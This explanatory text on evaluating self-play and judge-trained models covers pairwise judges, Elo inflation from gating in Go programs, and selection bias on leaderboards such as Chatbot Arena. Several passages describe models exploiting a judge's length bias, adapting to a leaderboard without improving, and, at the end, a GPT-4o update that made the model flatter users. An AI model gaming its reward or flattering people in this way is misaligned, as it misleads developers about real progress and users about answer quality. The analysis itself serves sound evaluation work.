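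Comparing answers clearly worked better here than giving each one an overall score. But GDPO's result suggests that handling separate scores carefully can work nearly as well. Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO when each answer got one overall score but worse when each criterion got its own, so skipping the division doesn't reliably help.

The same judge model supplied the training rewards and these test scores, so the researchers had a different judge score the models from the end of the first pass. The four tournament versions tested scored between 38.6 and 43.1, and the best alternative scored 35.5. This is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned the first judge's preferences, though both judges belong to the Qwen family and may share some preferences.

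### Resolving contradictory judgments

A knockout can't show whether the judge contradicts itself, because the judge never compares most pairs of answers. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare every pair, so they have to deal with any cycles in the judge's preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

RRC's judge writes an analysis before it chooses between two answers. It can compare the same pair several times and take the majority choice. To remove any remaining cycles, RRC uses the Kemeny rule, which looks for the order that agrees with as many votes as possible. As a shortcut, RRC settles the most lopsided pair first, then the next most lopsided, and ignores any result that contradicts the order so far.

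Suppose each pair of answers gets eight votes, and A beats B 8–0, B beats C 7–1, and C beats A 5–3. The shortcut places A above B, then B above C. This already puts A above C, so the shortcut ignores C's narrow win over A. The final order agrees with 18 of the 24 votes, more than any other order. Without this step, all three answers would get the same reward, because each has one win.

An answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers ranked below it, so the best of eight gets 0.7 however large its lead. Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards reflect the size of the differences in quality, which they call margin awareness. This is only partly true, in that a much better answer tends to win more comparisons. Once RRC has put eight answers in a strict order, GRPO's formula gives them the same advantages as ArenaRL's, from +1.53 to −1.53.

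The researchers compared RRC with a common method that uses the judge's probability of preferring an answer as its reward. These probabilities can be nearly useless because the judge's written analysis often determines its verdict. For a related judge that rated answers one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

With an 8-billion-parameter judge, ranking raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, from 35.8% to 38.7%. Voting and cycle removal raised it to 40.0%. In a separate test, leaving out cycle removal lowered the result by 1.9 points with this judge and by 0.6 with a smaller one. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems with known answers, ranking raised the score from 41.2 to 46.4. The MATH-500 result is the stronger evidence of real improvement because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

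More judge calls don't explain the gains either. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls as RRC, using the smaller judge, it reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for RRC.

### Comparing answers with a fixed reference

Another version of RRC compares each answer with eight reference answers that a fixed model wrote in advance, instead of ranking the answers against each other. It rewards an answer for each reference answer it beats. This version reached 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, or 41.3% with voting. Training took 10.6 hours, including about an hour to write the reference answers, while the version that compares every pair took 13.2 hours.

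Unlike ranks, these rewards can rise for the whole group, so their average shows whether the model is improving. Wang and colleagues argue that the references should stay fixed. If they came from the current model, the same answer would earn less as the model improved, and the goal of training would keep moving. That is a drawback, but in self-play the moving goal also keeps providing a learning signal.

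A fixed reference, like a fixed opponent, becomes less useful once the model nearly always beats it. Most groups then contain only wins, and GRPO learns nothing from them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) explains that if a developer adds artificial failures to such a group, every real answer gets the same positive advantage, so the advantage doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

The few groups that still produce a signal may be misleading. Suppose every answer is better than the reference, but the judge wrongly picks the reference in 2% of comparisons. About 15% of groups then contain at least one false loss, and these errors provide the entire signal. In a group with just one false loss, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

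Using several references of different quality delays this problem, and replacing them as the model improves avoids it. RRC's fixed references worked well in a run with 7,500 training prompts, but that doesn't show how long they would keep working in a longer run.

### The judge's limits

Even with opponents that keep improving, a model can't learn from differences that the judge can't detect. Training can make those differences harder to detect by making the answers more alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average number of distinct answers on a test of variety from 5.28 to 2.08. When they multiplied each answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differed from the others, the average was 5.49, and the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO.

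GRPO can weaken incentives for a model to vary its answers. Gao and colleagues show that a simple bonus for differing from other answers keeps only three sevenths of its intended weight in a group of eight answers, and none in a group of two.

Voting can make a judge more accurate if its errors are independent. Nine votes from a judge that is right 60% of the time produce the right majority 73% of the time. But voting can't correct a bias that affects every vote, such as a bias toward long answers. Showing the answers in both orders can't correct that bias either, because it favors the longer answer in either position.

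Consistent preferences of this kind do more damage than random errors because they don't average out. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In a group of eight answers that differ only in length, the longest wins 4.2 of its seven comparisons on average and the shortest wins 2.8. Training then makes the model's answers longer. This growth has no natural stopping point, because a length that wins now will be only average later.

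The risk grows as the model improves. Quality decides most comparisons while some answers are clearly better than others, but once they are all about equally good, the judge's preferences for things unrelated to quality can decide the ranking. The top-ranked answer still gets its full advantage, so the model's lead in the judge's rankings can keep growing after the model has stopped getting better.

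Developers can watch for this by tracking answer length during training and by testing the model on problems with known solutions. They can also have people, or a judge from a different model family, compare the current model with an earlier checkpoint. If the training judge strongly prefers the newer model and the other judges don't, further training with that judge is unlikely to help.

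## Promoting checkpoints and measuring the lead

Some self-play systems compare new checkpoints with old ones during training. AlphaGo Zero used gating, which means promoting a new checkpoint only if it beats the current best by a set score. Every 1,000 training steps, Silver and colleagues saved a checkpoint and had it play 400 games against the best network so far. A checkpoint that won more than 55% of them became the new best network and generated the next self-play games. Otherwise the old network kept generating them, while training continued from the latest parameters. The three-day run produced about 700 checkpoints, so gating took roughly 280,000 games, compared with 4.9 million for training.

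Leela Zero also used gating, as did its score-trained variant, Leela Zero Score, where exactly 55% was enough.

Gating protects the training data from bad updates. A checkpoint 20 Elo points weaker than the current best has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. But gating matches are a poor measure of progress, because some checkpoints pass by luck.

### How luck inflates a rating

A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. Suppose that a candidate is exactly as strong as the current best. It wins 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10 games. To reach 55% it needs 220 wins, two standard deviations above the average. This happens 2.6% of the time, or about once in 40 tries. (AlphaGo Zero's rule required 221 wins, which happens about once in 50.)

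If the developer rates the candidate by that same match, its rating rises by at least 35 points, and by 41 on average, although it hasn't improved. The table extends the calculation to candidates that are better.

| True gain in Elo points | Chance of promotion | Average rise in rating after a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 41 |
| 10 | 8% | 42 |
| 20 | 21% | 44 |
| 35 | 52% | 48 |
| 50 | 82% | 56 |
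| 100 | nearly 100% | 100 |

Small gains all look alike in these ratings. If each promotion in a run adds about 42 points, the true gain per promotion could be ten points or zero.

False gains also accumulate, because a stalled run keeps producing candidates. If 700 equally strong checkpoints went through AlphaGo Zero's gate, about 14 would pass by luck, and the rating would rise by nearly 600 points without any improvement. AlphaGo Zero really was improving, so luck could inflate its ratings less. Silver and colleagues also tested it against outside programs.

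Pasqualini and colleagues used promotion matches to rate Leela Zero Score's best network at 4,720 after 56 promotions. But that network scored 48% against a SAI network rated about 3,000, which implies a rating of only about 2,990. Both scales set a randomly playing network at zero, so roughly 1,700 of the 4,720 points were inflation. The last 24 promotions added 42 points each on average, about what luck alone would produce.

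Lucky promotions probably don't explain all of the inflation. The first 16 promotions added about 170 points each, and luck can't account for much of a gain that large. A candidate trains on games its predecessor played, so it may learn to beat that network in ways that don't work against others.

The simplest correction is to play a second match after each promotion and use only the second match for the rating. An equally strong candidate that was promoted by luck will score 50% on average in that match. A longer promotion match can also detect smaller gains. With 1,600 games and a threshold of 52.5%, false promotions are about as rare as before, but the threshold corresponds to a gain of 17 points instead of 35.

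### Training without a gate

Some developers train without gating, as in AlphaZero and SAI's first run on the 9×9 board. In that run, SAI's strength sometimes dropped sharply and recovered almost at once, and Morandin and colleagues think the lack of gating may be the cause. In a second run, they compared ten candidates per generation with the previous network and promoted the one that did best. The fluctuations were smaller, but it wasn't clear that the system learned any better.

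Averaging is another way to smooth out bad updates. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program that always played against its latest copy. Alongside the current parameters θ, they kept a running average, which they updated after each training iteration:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × θ

The average covers roughly the last 1,000 iterations, so one bad update barely changes it. The researchers tested it by playing the averaged network against the current one at 39 points in each of three runs, with 500 games per comparison. The average was weaker for the first few thousand iterations because it still contained many poor early parameters. From iteration 4,000 on, it was stronger in every comparison, by an average of 65 Elo points, and it was still 32 points stronger at the end. The researchers counted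 every match, not only the ones the average won, so these figures don't have the bias of a gate.

### Linking the generations

A chain of matches between neighbouring networks would be unreliable even without lucky promotions. Each 400-game match measures a gap with a standard error of about 17 points. Over 56 matches, these errors combine to about 130 points.

Morandin and colleagues therefore matched each of SAI's networks against many more opponents. Each network played those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations before and after it. Every fourth network also played 16 members of a slowly changing panel, and every third played the corresponding network from the other training run. This produced about 13,000 pairings among roughly 1,000 networks, with at least 30 games per pairing. The researchers then fitted all the ratings at once. If a network beats its predecessor by luck, its results against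 networks 12 generations older will lower its rating again.

The newest networks in the second run still seemed overrated, possibly because they had mostly played older and weaker ones. This is a problem because the newest network's rating usually matters most. The two runs also shared a design, so they may have shared weaknesses that no match between them would reveal.

Along with games between their own programs, Silver and colleagues included the games that two earlier versions of AlphaGo had played against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They explain that AlphaGo's ratings would have been unrealistically high without these games. But a short match gives only a rough estimate of a lead. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol suggests a lead of about 240 points, with a 95% interval from about 160 points behind to 900 ahead.

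### A procedure for measuring a lead

A developer who wants to know how far ahead a system is can combine these methods:

1. Choose one version of the system and don't change it during the test. Give both sides the same thinking time, and have each play half the games from each side of the board. This can matter a great deal. When SAI's strong networks played against themselves, White won about three-quarters of the games.
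2. Find outside anchors, which are opponents with known ratings that took no part in the system's training or promotion. Some should be close to it in strength. Pasqualini and colleagues first tried a panel in which even the second-weakest network, rated 3,500, won every game. That result could only set an upper limit, so they chose weaker opponents.
3. Use several anchors that differ in strength and style, because a single one can mislead.
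4. Play enough games for the precision required.
5. Report an interval as well as the estimate. If the strongest rival is only known once the results are in, the interval should allow for that choice.
6. Add a fixed outside test. On a 7×7 board, for example, strong Go players have worked out what they believe is perfect play, and the best SAI networks chose the same opening moves.

Leela Zero Score's results against four SAI networks show why one anchor isn't enough. Each row gives the Elo rating calculated from 200 games against that opponent alone.

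| Opponent's approximate rating | Leela Zero Score's win rate | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 2,730 |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 2,940 |
| 3,000 | 48.0% | 2,990 |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 3,210 |

The first figure is imprecise because it depends on just three losses. The 220-point difference between the last two figures is too large to be chance, so no single rating describes this network well. A developer who tested it only against the strongest opponent would overestimate how well it does against the others.

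The number of games needed depends on how one-sided the match is. If a player wins a share P of *n* games, the standard error of the rating gap is approximately

174 / √(n · P(1 − P))

Measuring the gap between two equal players to within 50 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 190 games. A 400-point lead takes about 560 games, and an 800-point lead about 4,700. For the 800-point lead, playing both the leader and the rival against a third player halfway between them reduces the total to about 2,200 games for the same precision. This works only if the three players' strengths fit closely on a single scale.

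Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) follow much of this procedure for five board games in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They play 1,024 games per test against a fixed opponent from a public library, which gives an interval of about 21 points either side when the players are evenly matched. They also train each system three times from different random starting points, which guards against a lucky training run in a way that extra games can't.

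### When one side wins every game

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but such a one-sided result gives little information about the size of the lead. If *p* is the chance of winning one game, the chance of winning 100 in a row is p¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is 0.970, so the result supports a lead of at least about 607 points with 95% confidence. It sets no upper limit, because a larger lead makes a perfect score more likely.

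| True lead | Chance of winning 100 games out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 400 | less than 0.01% |
| 600 | 4% |
| 800 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 1,200 | 90% |

Leads of 1,000 and 1,200 points would usually produce the same match result. If a rating program reports a specific lead for such a match, that number is based on something other than the result, such as games against third parties or a built-in assumption that extreme gaps are unlikely.

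Even the lower limit holds only if the games are independent. Two programs that always choose their top-rated move may repeat the same game, and a hundred copies of one win are one piece of evidence. If only 20 of the 100 games were different, the lower limit would fall to about 320 points. Random openings make repeats less likely, as does an opponent that varies its moves. The fixed opponents of Ota and colleagues pick moves at random according to their network's probabilities.

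A handicap can also measure a one-sided lead. When SAI's strong networks played White against a much weaker one, they won 97% of their games with no penalty or a four-point penalty, 79% with a six-point penalty and 15% with an eight-point penalty. The games were about even at seven points, so it is more useful to describe the lead as seven points on a 9×9 board than as a 97% win rate.

### A lead over human players

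The program Straka and colleagues trained to play Generals.io is a more realistic example, because its opponents could beat it. Players of the game move armies across a map they can only partly see, and win by capturing the opponent's base. One fixed version of the program played on the game's public ladder for two months in 2026. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings.

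The program's lead in these standings varied from 2.7 to 20.4 of the site's rating points, although the program never changed. The variation came from the other players' form, the program's own run of results, and the rating system, which lowers a player's score when that score is uncertain and started a new season partway through.

For a steadier measure, Straka and colleagues recalculated Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period. Everyone started at 1,500, and after each game a player's rating changed by

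K · (result − expected score)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The setting *K* determines how quickly ratings react, and a rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games.

| K | Games that a rating reflects | Lead over the strongest other player | 95% lower limit | Chance that another player is rated at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 154 | +66 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 137 | −7 | 6% |
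| 40 | 10 | 156 | −102 | 25% |

The estimated lead hardly depends on *K*, but its reliability does. The program is almost certainly ahead when *K* is 10, while its lead could easily be luck when *K* is 40, because ten games are too few to measure any player's strength accurately.

To find the lower limits, the researchers drew a random sample of the period's 62 days, allowing repeats, and recalculated every rating from those days' games. They repeated this 20,000 times, each time comparing their program with the highest-rated other player, because in a comparison group of more than 14,000, some players are bound to be on a lucky streak. Comparing the program only with the player who was second in the real data would have made the lead look more certain than it was.

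Straka and colleagues conclude that their program was the strongest on the ladder with over 95% confidence under five of six rating settings. Three of the six settings use OpenSkill instead of Elo. Elo with *K* at 20 reaches that confidence only if the comparison leaves out players with fewer than 100 games, which raises the lower limit on the program's lead from −7 to +17. Excluding players with short records is reasonable, but the five-of-six result depends on it.

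With a low *K*, however, ratings climb slowly from 1,500, so strong players with few games may still be underrated at the end. The program had played 1,147 games, while no other player in the top ten had played more than 403. Part of its lead at *K* = 10 could therefore come from having played more games.

Head-to-head results don't depend on the choice of *K*. The program beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, which corresponds to a lead of about 180 points with a 95% lower limit of about 130. It beat shimatetsu by 32 games to 18, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points with a 95% lower limit of about 7. The program is clearly better than Mithraaaa and probably better than shimatetsu. A lead of 100 to 200 points over the best humans fits all of these results.

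The upper end is harder to determine. Straka and colleagues estimated the rating a human would need to win half of the games against their program. Using all its games against humans, they got 132 on the site's scale, with an interval from 120 to 151. Using only the games against players rated 90 or above, they got 123, with an interval from 108 to 217. The strongest human opponent was rated 109, so both estimates extrapolate beyond the ratings of the players it faced.

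### Ratings that shift with the pool

The choice of opponents can change a lead even when no player changes. Ota and colleagues ran a small Othello tournament to check that their version of AlphaZero was a fair baseline for their method. It included their AlphaZero, an older open-source program called AlphaZero-General, the fixed opponent from their other tests, and a player that chose moves at random. Each pair played 100 games. The table shows AlphaZero's lead over the fixed opponent, calculated from different subsets of these results.

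| Results used | AlphaZero's lead over the fixed opponent |
|---|---|
| Games between the two (AlphaZero won 58%) | 56 points |
| Games against AlphaZero-General (87% against 83%) | 55 points |
| Games against the random player (97% against 100%) | behind, by an amount that can't be calculated |
| All games among the four players | 46 points |
| All games, if the pool held ten such random players | 23 points behind |

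The last row is hypothetical and assumes that every random player got the same results as the real one. It shows how a pool full of weak opponents could reverse the order of two strong programs. Under a Bradley–Terry model, a strong player should lose almost no games to a very weak one, so each such loss lowers its rating a lot.

AlphaZero's three-point shortfall against the random player may well be due to chance. If it came from three lost games, and the two programs were equally reliable, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three losses were AlphaZero's. But a calculation in which three games against a random player outweigh a 58–42 head-to-head result doesn't measure what most developers want to know.

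Leaving out very uneven pairings avoids the problem and requires fewer games. Pasqualini and colleagues did this when they rated Leela Zero Score, playing only the pairings close enough to be informative. If reliability against weak opponents matters, it is better reported separately. A developer who tracks a lead over time should keep the pool the same or recalculate the old ratings whenever it changes. Otherwise, adding weak opponents can make the system appear to improve or decline.

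### Draws and near-perfect play

Draws shrink rating gaps. Morandin and colleagues calculate a gap from the shares of wins, draws and losses as

400 · log₁₀[(wins + ½ draws) / (losses + ½ draws)]

The table applies this formula to a player that never loses.

| Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 191 |
| 28% | 72% | 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 35 |
| 1% | 99% | 0% | 3 |

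The second row is AlphaZero's chess result against Stockfish. If perfect play leads to a draw, two players draw more of their games as they approach perfect play, and the gap between them falls towards zero even if the weaker player never wins. A small gap between two very strong programs can therefore mean that the game leaves little room to show a difference.

The formula can also give the same lead for very different records. A player that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest has the same 35-point lead as one that wins 55% and loses 45%. Over 400 games, the first player's score has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the second, so its lead is much better established. Reporting wins, draws and losses along with the rating preserves this information.

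The promotion threshold needs adjusting for the same reason. If 90% of games are draws, a candidate must win all the others to score 55%. An equally strong candidate would almost never pass by luck, but most real improvements would fail too. A lower threshold would promote more of them while keeping false promotions rare.

Changing the rules to remove draws doesn't remove the compression. Go programs usually play with a komi of 7.5 points, and the half point makes a tie impossible. SAI's networks estimated that 7 points would be fair on a 9×9 board. If that is right, a komi of 7.5 slightly favours White, and two perfect players would each win every game as White and lose every game as Black. Each would score 50% overall, the same as if every game were drawn.

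### Whether the lead carries over to other tasks

A training method's lead at one game is weak evidence of its lead at another. Ota and colleagues compared their method, KLENT, which trains without look-ahead search, with Gumbel AlphaZero, a more efficient version of AlphaZero that trains with it. They trained separate networks for each game with the same budget and tested both methods against the same fixed opponent, with all players using look-ahead search. The last column shows the leads calculated from the two win rates.

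| Game | Average number of legal moves | KLENT's win rate | Gumbel AlphaZero's win rate | KLENT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi (a small form of shogi) | 7.5 | 63% | 67% | −31 |
| Othello | 8.0 | 55% | 47% | 56 |
| Gardner Chess (played on a 5×5 board) | 9.5 | 81% | 70% | 105 |
| 9×9 Go | 42.3 | 89% | 37% | 456 |
| Hex | 90.6 | 98% | 47% | 697 |

The differences in Animal Shogi and Othello could be chance, and the leads in Go and Hex depend on a single anchor. But KLENT's lead clearly grows with the number of legal moves, and a test on Animal Shogi alone would have shown no advantage. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation that looking ahead during training takes a lot of computation when there are many moves to consider.

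A trained model's skill at one task may not carry over to another. Of the two language models that Yuan and colleagues trained on tic-tac-toe, the better tic-tac-toe player was worse at Connect Four and Hanabi.

Comparing a model only with its untrained version can mislead a developer who hopes that game training will improve general reasoning, because almost any training can teach a model to finish its answers and put them in the required format, which alone can raise a test score. A fairer comparison would include two more copies of the model, one given the same amount of training on ordinary problems and one trained on the same game against a fixed opponent. If the self-play model does better than the copy trained on ordinary problems, the game has added something that ordinary training doesn't. If it also does better than the copy that played a fixed opponent, the benefit probably comes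 from having an opponent that improves.

The test must also be large enough to detect a plausible gain. On a 30-question maths competition, a gain of 5 percentage points is less than two questions, and the standard error for a model that gets half the answers right is about 9 points. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Each method also needs several training runs, because a larger test does not reduce the variation between runs.

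## Choosing a model by its leaderboard position

A developer usually ends a project with several variants of a model and must choose one to release. If it picks the one with the highest score on a public leaderboard, that score is probably too high, for the same reason that lucky promotions inflate ratings in self-play. This error is called selection bias. The chosen variant may also be better than the others, so the developer needs to know how much of its score is luck.

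### From votes to a rating

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between the answers of two unnamed models, or declare a tie. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the platform converts each model's fitted Bradley–Terry strength into a score:

Arena score = 1000 + (400/ln 10) · β

Here β is the natural logarithm of the model's strength, so a gap between two scores means the same as a gap between Elo ratings. Against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

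Developers can also enter unreleased variants under code names. Voters compare these variants like any other model, and the developer sees how each one scores. It can then release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

### How much of the top score is luck

Suppose a developer tests ten equally strong variants, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner looks about 15 points too strong. The overestimate is about 20 points with 27 variants and 25 with 100. Collecting four times as many votes on each variant halves it.

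If the variants differ in strength, the highest score is also more likely to belong to a better one. Let σ_t be the standard deviation of their true strengths and σ_n the standard error of each score. The share of the winner's advantage over the average variant that is real is then

σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_n²)

The table applies this formula with a standard error of 10 points.

| Spread of true strengths (σ_t) | Variants tested | Winner's score above the average variant | Real gain | Error |
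|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 27 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 27 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 27 | 44.7 | 35.7 | 8.9 |

Testing more variants therefore increases both the real gain and the error. A developer has good reason to test several variants, but shouldn't use the same votes to choose the winner and to report its lead. As with promotion matches, a second round of votes on the winner alone removes the error.

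### Meta's private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought this practice to wide attention. Its researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, asking the models who they were and who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Sixteen more Meta variants appeared on the platform's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

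These counts rely on the models' answers about their own identity. Some variants identified themselves only once or twice, and a few of the platform's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Several of the researchers also work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. The private scores were never published, so nobody outside Meta and the platform can calculate how much Meta gained.

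The researchers simulated the possible gain instead. In the paper's summary of this result, testing ten variants raises the highest score by about 100 points, but in the fuller description and the appendix, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. These results imply different assumptions about how much the variants' true strengths vary. With 3,000 votes per variant, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 26 points in true strength, while a 100-point gain from ten requires about 65.

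Most of either gain would come from choosing a better variant. In the 50-point case, that would account for about 47 points and luck for only three. The paper counts the whole gain as bias and notes that it doesn't disappear as votes accumulate, but the part that remains is a true difference in how much voters like the variants. For 50 identical variants, where the whole gain is luck, the paper's formula gives 17.7 points. That approximation is too high, and the exact average is about 14.

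The ranking can be unfair even when the gain is real. If one developer can test 20 variants and another can enter only one, the leaderboard compares the first developer's best model with a typical model from the second. The first developer may then rank higher even if its models are weaker on average.

The researchers also tried private testing on the live platform. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points. If those are 95% intervals, identical models would differ by at least 17 points in about a quarter of such tests. Luck alone can therefore move a model several places, though the usual benefit of entering two copies would be about six points at this level of precision.

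In a second test, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so luck is a less likely explanation here. The gain from releasing the higher-scoring version would probably have been part real and part error.

### The operators' reply

The platform's operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, and that this prevents developers from simply reporting their highest test score. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators had not addressed the main complaint, that developers could test dozens of models and publish only the best. The operators also disputed that entering more variants automatically brings an advantage, according to the news site The Decoder.

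In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, within the system's limits, and to mark retired models more clearly. Previously, a privately tested model could appear on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Under the new policy, if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena labels the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

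The operators say that selection bias vanishes rapidly as fresh votes come in, but the speed depends on whether the platform combines them with the old ones. After 2,000 test votes each, the top-rated of 27 equally strong variants is rated about 16 points too high. If the rating pools all votes, 2,000 fresh ones cut the error to about eight points, and 6,000 cut it to about four. A rating based only on the fresh votes would have no selection error. A developer that tests exactly ten variants avoids the provisional label, although its top-rated variant could start about 12 points too high.

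*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the platform permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants each developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena proposes opening private testing to everyone, which would make the competition fairer without making the scores more accurate. If two developers each choose the top scorer from 27 similar variants, their scores are inflated by about the same amount, and the inflation mostly cancels when the two are compared. Both would still look too strong next to a developer that entered only one variant.

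### Auditing claims when the number of variants is secret

An outsider can't correct a score for selection without knowing how many variants the developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried without invalidating its published lead.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six automatic tests instead of by votes. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than a close-ranked model from another developer. A common statistical standard requires a lead of at least 1.645 standard errors, which equally good models would reach by luck 5% of the time. Only three of the 394 leads met this standard, even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

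The models in those 391 pairs may still have differed in quality, but the tests couldn't show which was better. Neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to be close, and models further apart would be easier to separate. The audit is a strong reason to ignore differences of one place on a crowded leaderboard, but it isn't evidence that the whole ranking is random.

For the few leads that do pass, the correction depends on how similar the hidden variants are. Two variants that get the same questions right and wrong both benefit from an easy set of questions, so testing the second adds little chance of a lucky high score. If the errors in any two variants' scores have correlation ρ, the selection error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table shows the effect for 27 equally strong variants. The second column assumes a standard error of 10 points. The other two come from Yang and Chen's calculations,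 which assume a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival model.

| Correlation between variants | Error in the best score | Lead required, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 15 points | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 13 points | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 11 points | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 7 points | 2.31 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.645 | 1 |

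The right correlation is hard to determine, even for models that anyone can test. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a maths test with 1,319. The correlation between versions was about 0.90 across all the questions together, but only 0.46 for the score they were studying, which was the average of the two test results. GSM8K counts for half of that average but has more random error, and the versions also differed more on it than on MMLU.

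When the researchers allowed for luck in which subjects MMLU covers as well as which questions it includes, the correlation of the average score rose to 0.92. An auditor therefore needs to decide what kind of luck to allow for before choosing a correction.

The leaderboard's first-place claim rested on a lead of 2.61 standard errors, well above the usual threshold. If the developer tested 27 hidden variants, the claim holds only if the correlation between them is at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. At a correlation of 0.56, this stricter calculation supports the claim for up to eight variants. By contrast, a lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later version of the leaderboard passed every main version of the test with 27 variants. These calculations don't show how many variants either developer actually tried.

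On Chatbot Arena, similarity between variants gives much less protection against selection error. Each variant collects its own votes on different requests, so one variant's luck is almost unrelated to another's. In public voting data for 52 models, Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between scores from the same developer. With correlations this low, a developer's extra variants add almost the full amount of selection error, however alike they are. The fitting method pushes these correlations slightly below zero, so Yang and Chen treat the result as an illustration.

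They suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they tested and request a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results. The record matters because the correction assumes a fixed list. It doesn't cover a developer that adapts to the leaderboard by using each round of scores to design the next variant.

### Training for voters

Adapting to a leaderboard can change scores far more than choosing among finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data taken from Chatbot Arena. Each resulting model then answered the 500 difficult requests in ArenaHard, which come from the platform, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

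| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to the Llama model | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The gain is equivalent to about 200 rating points, ten times the error from picking the best of 27 equal variants in the earlier example. MMLU accuracy didn't improve, which the researchers take as a sign that the model adapted to the leaderboard without becoming better overall.

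The evidence is stronger for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a model can become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning new facts. People who make the kinds of requests found on the platform might really prefer the new model. The comparison also used a judge model instead of human voters, and the researchers trained only one model on each mixture.

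Access to recent requests can help a developer because people often ask the same things. Among the requests the researchers received through Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Developers don't get equal access. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the platform's data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

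A developer can also tune a model's style for the leaderboard. When Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place in April 2025, some users were puzzled because it seemed worse to them than models ranked below it. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. The ranking therefore didn't apply to the model that people could use. Without a controlled comparison, it's unclear how many places Maverick gained from the change in style.

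Optimising for approval can also make a model flatter its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The update included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Users were also rating single answers rather than choosing between rivals.

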